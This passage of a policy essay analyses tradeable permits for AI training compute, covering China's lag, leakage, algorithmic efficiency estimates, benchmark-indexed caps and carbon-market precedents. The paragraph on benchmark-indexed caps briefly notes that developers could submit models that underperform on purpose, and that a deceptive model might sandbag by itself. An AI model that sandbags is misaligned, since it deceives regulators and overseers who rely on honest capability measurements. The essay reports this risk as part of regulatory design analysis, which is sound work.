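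A government could lower the cost further by issuing more permits than developers want and tightening the cap only when someone crosses a published danger threshold. Until then, permits would cost almost nothing if there were no price floor, and officials would get practice counting compute and running auctions. Fist and colleagues propose something close to this.

A compulsory cap is fairer to cautious companies than voluntary promises are, because careless competitors also have to buy permits. But a national cap binds only the country that adopts it, which puts that country's companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. Officials could also misuse the permit system, which would sell rights worth $10 billion a year in the main example. Published auction rules give officials less discretion than case-by-case approval would, but no design can guarantee that officials won't favour particular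 companies.

A strict cap in 2027 would fail these standards, but a loose cap with a trigger might meet them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for a similar balance, in which governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building their own capacity.

Waiting is a problem because a permit market takes a long time to set up. Officials have to define what counts as training, appoint auditors, run an auction and probably win some lawsuits. Fist and colleagues themselves warn that capabilities could accelerate with little notice, and they expect unprepared governments to react to a crisis with cruder measures, such as a ban on data centres. A government that wants the option of a cap would therefore have to pass the law well before it knows whether it needs one.

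### Whether China would catch up

If only the United States limited training compute, Chinese developers could keep training models without that limit. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The smaller figure relies on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The larger one starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories recover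 about 6.5 of those months through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The growth rates cited earlier give almost the same answer. If each year training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a 16-fold gap takes 13.4 months to close. By the same arithmetic, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose only about 3.3 months. ChinaTalk uses similar reasoning to conclude that restricting inputs would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

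A falling cap would do more harm than a single cut, because the loss grows every year. Suppose American laboratories start with 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, the American cap falls by 10% a year, and Chinese training compute grows fourfold a year. China would catch up in about 22 months. If a chip shortage limited Chinese growth to a doubling each year, it would take about 42 months. If the American cap instead doubled every year, American laboratories would keep some lead in compute for four years, even against fourfold Chinese growth. For a country acting alone, a cap that rises more slowly than the current trend is therefore much safer than one that falls.

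Chinese laboratories might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. *America First*, an essay from August, discusses whether pacing American models alone could therefore slow progress worldwide. It could help for a while, but the effect would fade as Chinese laboratories caught up and had less to copy.

All of this depends on the size of the American lead, which nobody can measure well. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead. It also suspects that Chinese laboratories gain more than 6.5 months by following American work, since they can buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, pick up published ideas and steal secrets. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* instead estimates that the lead shrank from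 12–14 months to only two or three while the United States tightened its export controls. On that estimate, giving up half of American compute could be enough to lose the lead.

An average also hides differences between skills. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. That skill could help a model build its successor, so if the American lead in it is small, the overall lead may be worth less than the average suggests.

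New safeguards against distillation could raise estimates of the American lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested for distillation by 90 to 99%. But it expects attackers to find ways around them, and Chinese resellers offer access to its models through foreign intermediaries. If the safeguards keep working, the American lead should grow, and the United States could cap training compute with less risk of losing it.

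### When customers switch

AI users can also move to models outside the scheme. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) formally models how users choose between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones in response to their relative cost. A policy that changes these costs can reduce uncontrolled spread, increase it, or have little effect.

A made-up example shows how each result can happen. Suppose 100 companies can use a monitored American model for $10 million a year. Each could instead run a downloaded model on its own machines. Counting the loss from weaker performance, the cost of doing so ranges evenly from $8 million to $18 million a year across the companies. Twenty companies choose the downloaded model. If developers pass on their permit costs and the monitored model's price rises to $12 million, 40 companies choose the downloaded one, so the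 policy has backfired. If the downloaded model had cost every company at least $13 million, none would have switched. If the price of monitored access rises and the government also makes the downloaded model much more expensive, some companies may stop using such AI altogether.

A price ceiling on permits helps by limiting how much the scheme can add to the cost of monitored access, but the alternatives get cheaper over time. Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so more people find it worth acquiring. A permit price that leads no customers to switch in the first year could lead many to switch in the third. Raising the ceiling by half every year, which kept total compute close to the cap in the earlier example, is therefore risky.

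### Limiting leakage

Export rules can slow the growth of compute in countries outside the scheme. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, fewer gaps in the controls on AI chips, and better tracking of where American chips go. In the earlier calculation, limiting the growth of Chinese compute to a doubling each year gave the United States another 20 months. The rules would also have to cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Asia Society's account of a narrowing gap is a reason to doubt that export controls work, although the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

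A permit law could also cover a company's training wherever it takes place. With one permit for every 10^26 FLOP, an American developer that used 10^27 FLOP in another country would need ten permits, the same as at home. To keep developers from avoiding the law by moving their headquarters, it could require permits for any large model sold in the United States, regardless of who trained it. The EU already applies a similar rule to the carbon emitted in making certain imports. A rule based on sales would miss open models, which foreign developers can publish for American companies to run for free.

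Governments with similar schemes could link them by accepting each other's permits. Suppose country A issues 100 permits and country B issues 50, and the price in millions of dollars at which developers would buy Q permits is 400 − 3Q in A and 190 − 3Q in B. A permit then costs $100 million in A and $40 million in B, so developers have a reason to move from A to B. Once the markets are linked, developers in A buy ten permits from B and the price settles at $70 million in both. The total is still 150 permits, and nobody can save on permits by moving.

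Each government then depends on the other to limit permits. If B issued 30 more permits, the price would fall to $25 million and developers in A would use 125, a quarter more than A's cap. The lower of the two price ceilings would also apply in both countries. If B had a hard ceiling of $60 million, developers in A could buy extra permits there at that price, even if A's ceiling were $150 million. Linked countries would therefore have to agree on a single price band and on how many permits each may issue.

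Trading permits between countries might work among allies but is hard to imagine between the United States and China. A government worried about a rival's AI would not want its own developers selling that rival the right to train more. Rivals would more likely keep separate caps, each conditional on the other.

Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join any global agreement. Chinese state media reacted coldly to Amodei's proposal, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's objection that the group had drafted its membership rules before announcing who was invited. Washington would probably have to negotiate the caps with Beijing from the start instead of inviting it to join a finished scheme.

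## Whether a limit on training compute still limits capability

If the United States and China both enforced a cap on training compute, developers could still get more capability from each FLOP. If training methods and data improve fast enough, models will keep improving even as the number of permits shrinks.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine the two trends in a quantity called effective compute:

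E = C × A

- E is effective compute.
- C is training compute in FLOP, which here includes pre-training, post-training and experiments.
- A is the gain in efficiency since a base year. If A is 3, developers can match a base-year model with a third of the FLOP.

Suppose the cap falls by 10% a year and efficiency triples each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 a year. After three years it is almost 20 times as large, although the regulator has withdrawn 27% of the permits. To keep effective compute level, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 67% every year, or by 83% if efficiency rose sixfold. Cuts that large would push the permit price to the ceiling. In the invented permit market, going from 100 permits to 33 raises the price from $100 million to $300 million, and under a hard ceiling of $150 million the regulator would have to sell back 50 of the 67 permits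 it withdrew.

The cap would still slow progress a good deal, because without it developers would be increasing their compute as well as their efficiency. The table is based on the assumptions that uncapped compute grows fourfold a year and that a cap doesn't change how fast efficiency improves.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute without a cap | Growth with a cap falling 10% a year | Time needed under the cap for one year's uncapped growth | Annual cut that keeps effective compute level |
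|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 times | 2.7 times | 2.5 years | 67% |
| 6 times | 24 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 years | 83% |
| 10 times | 40 times | 9 times | 1.7 years | 90% |
| 20 times | 80 times | 18 times | 1.5 years | 95% |

Most of the delay comes from stopping compute growth, and very little from the 10% cut. With threefold efficiency gains, a constant cap alone would stretch one year's growth to about 2.3 years.

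It is uncertain how fast effective compute would grow without a cap. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates growth of about tenfold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and efficiency improves two- to sixfold.

### How fast efficiency improves

MIRI's proposed agreement used an efficiency gain of three times a year, a figure that goes back to a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, not counting post-training.

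Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six times a year. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Then they related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute alone, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, with each family built using one recipe, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives 5.9.

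The weak point is the estimate of k, which uses only 12 models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold annual gain and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold one. With statistical error, the range is from one to 50 times. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods and data would contribute about 0.3 points of that even if compute stayed constant, and cutting compute by 10% a year would reduce the gain by only 0.02 points. On these central estimates, frontier models would improve about half as fast under a falling cap as they do now.

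MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) produced much higher numbers by measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on a widely used index, it tracked the least compute used to reach that score among models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 per year and a weighted average factor of about 60. MIRI's overall estimate is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

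This method is sensitive to outliers. One score level implied an annual improvement of about 30,000 times, and another implied only two times. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute, but dropping the suspected models only lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic and the post's author made fairly close forecasts for the following year, of about 13 and 20 times respectively.

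The catch-up rate should not go into the formula for a capped frontier, because companies catch up partly through distillation, which doesn't help the company that already has the strongest model. But the rate matters for exemptions. If a permit law exempted runs below 10^24 FLOP, then after three years a run just under that limit would match a base-year run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at a catch-up rate of threefold a year, or 8 × 10^27 FLOP at twentyfold a year. Both figures assume that somebody had already built a model that good.

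Newer estimates mostly put growth in training efficiency at between three and ten times a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling every 4.5 months, which is growth of about 6.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of ten times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of two to 50. It also reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. A regulator who set the cap using any one of these numbers could easily be off severalfold within a year.

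### Whether a cap would slow efficiency too

The formula treats a doubling of efficiency as equal to a doubling of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that this is correct only if better methods help equally at every scale. If they help large runs more, some of the past decade's efficiency gains came from growth in compute, and a cap would stop further gains from that source.

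Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing known improvements from a small language model. The 2024 estimate implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale, the improvements they tested and others from the literature together explained less than 100-fold. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about a 29th to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale.

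Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023 and found that the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so developers could keep gaining from these two old ideas just by buying more chips.

As an extreme case, suppose 88% of a sixfold annual gain disappears when compute stops growing. The remaining gain is 6^0.12, or about 1.24 times a year, so under a cap falling 10% a year, effective compute would grow by only 12% a year. This estimate probably overstates how much the cap would limit capability. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that conclusions about 10^23 FLOP require extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. They also left out post-training. Capabilities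 have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

A cap could also slow efficiency gains by limiting experiments. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers need large test runs to find out which to keep. A scheme that required permits for experiments would make those tests more expensive.

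Scarcity also gives developers a stronger reason to use compute efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how Chinese and open-model companies try to do this to make up for having far less compute than the leaders. A permit price would give the leaders the same incentive. A carbon market is meant to create this incentive, because a factory that saves fuel emits less. But a developer that saves FLOP can use them to train a more capable model, so the incentive works against a limit on capability.

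### What a permit for the final run misses

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' research spending on compute that went to final runs, meaning the pre-training and post-training of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

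These are shares of spending, and final runs take a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often. If OpenAI's other research used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would be about 18% of its research FLOP. No comparable figure for a leading laboratory in 2026 seems to be public. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, but the $4.1 billion is not broken down into final runs and the rest.

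A law that counted only pre-training would also miss reinforcement learning, which reasoning models use to learn to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as they would have with ten times more training compute.

Synthetic data is harder to count because a developer makes it by running a finished model, which looks the same to a regulator as serving customers. Distillation can also save a great deal of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute. If the larger model predates the scheme or belongs to a foreign company, nobody surrenders permits for training it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude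 models.

Developers can also raise a model's abilities after training by running it for longer on each task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that developers can cut the compute needed per answer tenfold by using ten to 100 times as much for training. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a developer short of permits could train a smaller model and run it for longer. The capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly, by 4.6-fold in a year according to a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

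Any size threshold gives developers a reason to divide their runs. If runs below 10^25 FLOP need no permit, a developer could try to split a 10^26 FLOP run into 11 stages, each below the threshold. If regulators count a company's total training compute for the year, reporting one run as several no longer helps the company, but inspectors would still have to find training spread over many small sites.

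### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. The August paper assumes a regime like the agreement proposed by MIRI, where Barnett works. It describes 15 ways such a regime could fail, including untrackable chips, thresholds that stop working, dangerous models that already exist, and a lack of political support.

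Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. At first, this progress lets developers train a dangerous model with fewer FLOP than the threshold allows, so governments have to lower the threshold. Eventually, people could train such a model on clusters too small to monitor. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one.

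He therefore expects governments to need restrictions on research if they want to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract notice. But monitoring researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

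A training limit also comes too late once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that no one has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted.

His standard is stricter than pacing requires. He wants high assurance that nobody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, and he acknowledges that some of his measures are less useful to governments that would accept less assurance. A permit scheme that delays such a model by two years is valuable even if the cap later stops working.

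### Counting all research compute

The simplest fix is to require permits for all compute not used to serve outside customers, perhaps with the exemption for published safety research described earlier. This would cover most of the compute left out when permits are required only for the final training run.

| Activity | Permit for the final run | Permit for all research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | Not counted | Counted |
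| Reinforcement learning | Counted if the law includes post-training | Counted |
| Synthetic data from the company's own models | Not counted | Counted |
| AI agents doing the company's research | Not counted | Counted |
| Data bought or taken from another company's model | Not counted | Not counted |
| Longer computation for customers | Not counted | Not counted |
| Runs split into stages below a size threshold | Not counted | Counted in the company's total |

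If permits covered experiments as well as the final training run, companies would have to choose between running more experiments and doing a larger final run, which they can avoid when permits cover only the final run. Capability should grow more slowly whichever they choose.

The broader count does not stop efficiency gains that come from published ideas, purchased data or clever research that needs few chips. If efficiency triples each year, a permit banked for one year is as useful as three permits were when it was banked, which makes hoarding more attractive. After three years, a limit of 20 permits per model would allow a model that would have taken 540 permits at the start. The body would have to shrink banked permits and the limit on single models along with the cap.

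### Adjusting the cap by a basket of benchmarks

Since nobody can predict efficiency gains, the body could measure progress and adjust the cap afterwards. It could give the best models the same set of tests every year, much as statistical offices price the same basket of goods to measure inflation, and cut the cap further when scores rose faster than planned. Heim and Koessler discuss "a nominal basket of benchmarks" as a possible basis for measuring effective compute, but they advise regulators not to use effective compute for now because nobody has agreed on which tests to use or when to run them.

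A basket of benchmarks can show that models are improving too fast, but not how many permits to withdraw. That number depends heavily on which estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* the body uses. Suppose it wants frontier capability to rise by only 0.2 points a year, a little over a third of the recent rate. It would have to cut the cap from 100 permits to 56 under the central estimates, to 74 under the Llama 2 estimates, and to 19 under the Llama 3.1 estimates.

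An indexed cap would also give developers a reason to seek low test scores, because these would bring more permits. At present they want high scores to attract customers. In the invented market, ten extra permits lower the permit price by $30 million, so a developer that buys 25 permits would save about $750 million. To lower scores, it could keep its best model in-house or submit a version that underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). Heim and Koessler warn that a deceptive model might sandbag by itself. Scores can also overstate the pace of progress when developers train for popular tests.

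The body could reduce both problems by writing secret tests and running them on internal models as well as released ones. It could also compare the results with the performance of the models customers use. This would make it fairly easy to catch a company that makes its model underperform on the tests while selling a much better one, but it would still be hard to catch a company that uses its best model only for its own research.

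Benchmarks also stop registering improvement when the best models approach 100%, and an index based on such a benchmark would leave the cap too loose. The method of Ho and colleagues helps because it combines overlapping tests of different difficulty, so newer tests can replace older ones without breaking the series. But it tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models have done well. Splitting one benchmark into two similar ones also roughly doubles its weight, so companies would lobby over which benchmarks the index includes. The formula may change too. Epoch AI moved its capabilities index to a new statistical model in November 2026, which is a routine improvement for a research group but could change the number of permits if a law relied on the index.

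Even a good index might not measure how well models do real work. Epoch AI also reported in November that the two models at the top of its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet its standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work. An average can also hide a model's strengths. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software-engineering benchmark than its overall capability predicted. The body could report coding separately and respond to gains there even when the average had barely moved.

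The index would also react late, because it covers only finished models. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. That false-positive rate may be acceptable for deciding when to investigate, but it is too high for automatically cancelling billions of dollars' worth of permits.

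A limited adjustment would be safer. The published schedule could cut the cap by 10% a year by default, and the body could increase the cut to as much as 50% if the basket, the body's own tests and evidence from inside the companies all pointed to faster progress. Developers would then know the range of future caps when they ordered chips, but not the exact caps. If efficiency is rising sixfold a year, effective compute would still triple a year under the maximum cut.

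## What price ceilings and floors have done in carbon markets

Governments have tried most of these rules on pollution. The EU opened its Emissions Trading System for power stations and industry in 2005. California has its own carbon market, and a group of states in the US Northeast has another, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which covers power plants. RECLAIM, a market in the Los Angeles area, began in 1994 and covered nitrogen and sulphur oxides, which pollute the local air. The main difference between these markets is what the regulator does when permits become very cheap or very expensive.

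| Market | When permits are cheap or plentiful | When permits are expensive or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Auctions shrink if companies hold too many permits | Auctions grow if companies hold too few |
| EU, heating and road fuel (from 2028) | Auctions shrink if companies hold too many permits | Up to 80 million extra permits a year above €45 |
| California | Auction floor, $27.94 in 2026 | Two reserve tiers, then a hard ceiling |
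| RGGI | Auction floor, and a rule that holds some permits back | A fixed reserve each year |
| RECLAIM in 2000 | No rule | A review of the programme at $15,000 a ton |

### The EU's surplus

The EU issued too many permits in its first years, and the price crashed. According to the World Economic Forum article, critics declared the market dead, regulators tightened the cap, and covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%. The recovery was slow. Another surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) shows that companies carried 1.75 billion unused permits from 2012 into the next trading period. That was enough to cover about 14 months of emissions at the average rate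 since then. Companies had also used about 1.1 billion credits from projects abroad in place of permits, which added to the surplus.

The EU had no price floor to take unwanted permits off the market. The price was still well below €10 a tonne in 2015, when the EU decided to create a Market Stability Reserve (Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). The reserve has operated since 2019 and is triggered by the number of unused permits in circulation, not by the price.

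| Unused permits in circulation | What happens to auctions over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The EU withholds 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The EU withholds the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Below 400 million | The EU adds 100 million from the reserve |

At the end of 2024, companies held 1,148 million unused permits. The EU therefore withheld 275.5 million permits, an amount equal to 24% of these, from auctions over the 12 months from September 2025 and put them in a reserve. A year later companies held 1,023 million, so another 190.5 million will go into the reserve by August 2027. Since 2023, the EU has cancelled any permits in the reserve beyond 400 million, more than three billion in total (The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*). Even so, companies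 still held over a billion unused permits at the end of 2025, 13 years after the surplus of 2012.

RGGI had the same problem on a smaller scale. At the end of 2020, its companies held 95.5 million surplus permits, almost as many as that year's cap of 96.2 million. The states lowered the caps for 2021 to 2025 to offset this surplus, according to Potomac Economics (2025), RGGI's market monitor. Spread evenly over the five years, the reduction is about 19 million permits a year.

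Banked permits weaken later caps, and they would weaken compute caps more because better algorithms make an old permit more useful every year. A compute regulator could copy the EU's reserve, but it would have to act much faster. The EU counted the permits in circulation at the end of 2025, published the number in June 2026 and will finish adjusting its auctions in August 2027. Training compute that grew fourfold a year would increase tenfold over those 20 months.

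The regulator could also make banked permits worth less. A market for nitrogen oxides in the eastern United States discounted them when the bank exceeded 10% of the year's allocation. A compute scheme with a cap of 100 permits might count the first ten banked permits in full and the rest at half value. If developers had saved 40 permits, they could use them for only 25 permits' worth of training.

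### California's floor

California sets a minimum price for its carbon auctions. In *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction*, von Kaenel and Mulkern (2026) report that companies paid only that minimum, $27.94, in February 2026 and did not buy everything on offer. Without the floor, the price would have fallen further. The Environmental Defense Fund, however, counts the February auction as sold out. It reports that the price in May was $28.81, 87 cents above the floor.

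The regulator finalised new rules in May, and the price of permits for use in later years rose $3.99 to $32.75 at the August auction. The Environmental Defense Fund's *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage* (2026) suggests that companies were responding to greater certainty about the rules.

California also has the most complete set of upper limits. It holds permits in a reserve with two price tiers. Under the California Air Resources Board's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025), it offers them for sale after any quarter in which the auction price reached 60% of the lower tier, and every September, before companies must surrender permits in November. A hard ceiling sits above the two tiers. A 2017 state law, AB 398, requires the regulator to spend the money from ceiling sales on emission cuts elsewhere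 that match the extra permits at least tonne for tonne. The ceiling made no practical difference in early 2026 because the auction price was so close to the floor.

The rule on ceiling revenue would be hard to apply to compute. In the earlier example of strong demand, the independent body sells 16.7 extra permits at $150 million each and collects $2.5 billion. California can pay for reductions outside its market, but nearly all developers capable of very large training runs would be inside the compute scheme, so the body would have few outside reductions to buy. It could spend the money on safety research, which might make the extra training less dangerous but would leave total compute above the cap.

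### Soft ceilings that ran out

RGGI provides better evidence on ceilings because prices there have reached them. In 2014 the states cut the cap from 165 million tons to 91 million and created a reserve of five million permits, according to Breaking Energy's *RGGI releases results of first carbon auction under new cap* (2014). The reserve opened at a trigger price of $4, twice the auction floor, and companies bought all five million permits at the first auction under the new cap. JD Supra's *Sold-Out RGGI Auction Triggers Cost Containment Reserve* gives the next year's trigger as $6, and Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* gives the reserve as ten million permits a year from then on.

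| Reserve release | Trigger price | What the price did next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $4.00 | Reached $5.21 in December 2014 |
| 2015 | $6.00 | Reached $7.50 in December 2015, a record until March 2021 |
| December 2021 | $13.00 | Reached a higher trigger in December 2023 |
| December 2023 | About $14.90 | Reached the next trigger in March 2024 |
| March 2024 | $15.92 | Rose to $21.03 at the next auction |
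| March 2025 | $17.03 | Cleared at $19.76 that day and $22.25 in September |

The early prices come from CleanTechnica's *RGGI Auction Extends US Carbon Market Winning Streak* (2015) and Energy Policy Update (2021). In 2015, the price could pass $6 only after that year's reserve ran out. The ceiling held in December 2021. The U.S. Energy Information Administration reports that the price reached the $13 trigger and that the auction sold 27 million permits, four million more than the one before. But in each of the four years when the reserve sold out, the price later rose to at least 25% above the trigger.

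In March 2025, RGGI offered 15.4 million ordinary permits and 8.1 million from the reserve, which increased supply by 53%, but the price still finished $2.73 above the trigger (RGGI, 2025). No reserve permits were left for the rest of the year (RGGI, September 2025 results). In *RGGI 63rd Auction*, the environmental group Acadia Center objects to such frequent releases because the reserve was meant for extraordinary circumstances. It wants a higher trigger so that prices have more room to rise. From 2027, the states will lower the cap faster and have a larger reserve with two tiers (Potomac Economics, *Secondary Market Report*, 2025).

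The EU has chosen a soft ceiling for its second carbon market, ETS2, which will cover fuel for heating and road transport. If the price exceeds €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, the EU will release extra permits. Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026) reports that negotiators doubled each release from 20 million to 40 million permits and allowed two a year, quadrupling the annual maximum. The reserve contains 600 million permits, according to the European Parliament, which is enough for seven and a half years at the maximum rate.

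Traders did not expect the original version to hold the price down. On 26 November 2025, the day before the Commission proposed the larger releases, permits for future delivery cost €70.98 (S&P Global's *Brussels adopts measures to curb price volatility in EU ETS2* (2025)). The trigger would have reached that level only if consumer prices had risen by 58% since 2020.

### RECLAIM in 2000 and 2001

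Southern California had no working ceiling when its permit market came under pressure. Wyman's *RECLAIM* describes a design in which the number of permits fell by 8% a year from 1994 to 2003. Each permit lasted 12 months, and companies could not bank them, although two overlapping permit cycles gave them a little flexibility. If the price reached $15,000 a ton, the regulator had to re-evaluate the programme but did not have to sell extra permits.

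During California's electricity crisis, power plants in the area generated much more electricity in 2000 than in earlier years, and most had not installed equipment to control emissions. According to the regulator, South Coast AQMD, they bought permits for 4,450 tons of nitrogen oxides that year for $111.7 million, or about $25,000 a ton. In 2001 the price reached a record $124,000 a ton, more than eight times the level that required a review.

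In January 2001, South Coast AQMD staff expected the high price to solve the problem eventually, because it gave companies a strong reason to install pollution controls (South Coast AQMD, 2001). But installation would take time, and prices would probably stay high until the equipment was running. The staff proposed urgent rule changes, and that May the district removed large power producers from the general market.

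A developer halfway through a large training run would be in a similar position to those power plants. It could not quickly finish the model with much less compute, so it might pay almost anything for the last few permits. A hard price ceiling would limit that cost, and so would letting developers bank some permits for later use. RECLAIM banned banking almost entirely, which left power plants in Los Angeles with no saved permits to use. The EU had the opposite problem, because unlimited banking left it with a surplus of permits for more than a decade.

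Both floors and ceilings have mattered in carbon markets, though economists often say that floors have mattered more. California's prices in early 2026 and the EU's long slump without a floor support that view. But RGGI has reached its ceiling repeatedly since 2021, and the lack of a ceiling harmed the Los Angeles market. A floor matters when the cap is looser than companies' demand, as a cautious first cap on compute probably would be. If demand then grew as fast as it has in the past, the ceiling would soon become the more important limit.

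### Governments change the rules

In early 2026, European politicians worried about energy prices called for the EU to weaken or suspend its carbon market. The Commission responded in April by proposing to stop cancelling permits in the reserve, which Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* describes as milder than some traders had feared. In October, Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise that keeps the cancellations but raises the threshold for them from 400 million permits to 700 million. Parliament approved it on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, and the Council still has to adopt it formally (Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*).

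A larger change may follow. In July the Commission proposed lowering the cap more slowly from 2031 (Dwyer, 2026, *Q&A*). The European Commission (2026) says this would extend the supply of new permits into the 2040s. The reserve would also absorb 12% of surplus permits instead of 24%.

ETS2 has met resistance before selling any permits. The EU has already postponed its start from 2027 to 2028, and Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic now want the option of waiting until 2030. They have also asked the Commission to suspend the first auctions, planned for January 2027, according to RMF24's *ETS2 to „dziesiątki miliardów euro obciążeń”. Premierzy V4 alarmują*. Eight other countries, including Germany and Spain, oppose further delay. As of 3 December, the official start was still 1 January 2028, and EU leaders had asked the Commission for a new assessment of the system's effects (The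 Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026)).

This is some evidence against Pizer's argument that a price ceiling reduces the pressure to relax a cap. The four countries still want to wait, even though ETS2 has a soft ceiling and the EU has quadrupled the number of extra permits it can release in a year. A hard ceiling might reassure them more, because fuel suppliers would then know the most they could pay for a permit.

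Governments have also changed the rules when permits were too cheap. The EU created its reserve to raise a low price, and the RGGI states cut their cap by 45% when permits were selling for close to the floor. The EU moved more slowly when prices were low. Its reserve took four years from decision to operation, while the higher cancellation threshold took less than eight months from proposal to Parliament's approval. The reserve was a much bigger reform, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, developers facing a ten-year schedule of falling compute caps would have good reason to doubt that the later caps will be kept, and to lobby against them.

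Compute permits would avoid one source of this pressure. ETS2 will raise heating and petrol bills, which voters notice. Most people would feel a permit price for AI training much less directly, and the loudest complaints would probably come from a few wealthy companies and from officials worried about foreign rivals.

### Where carbon and compute differ

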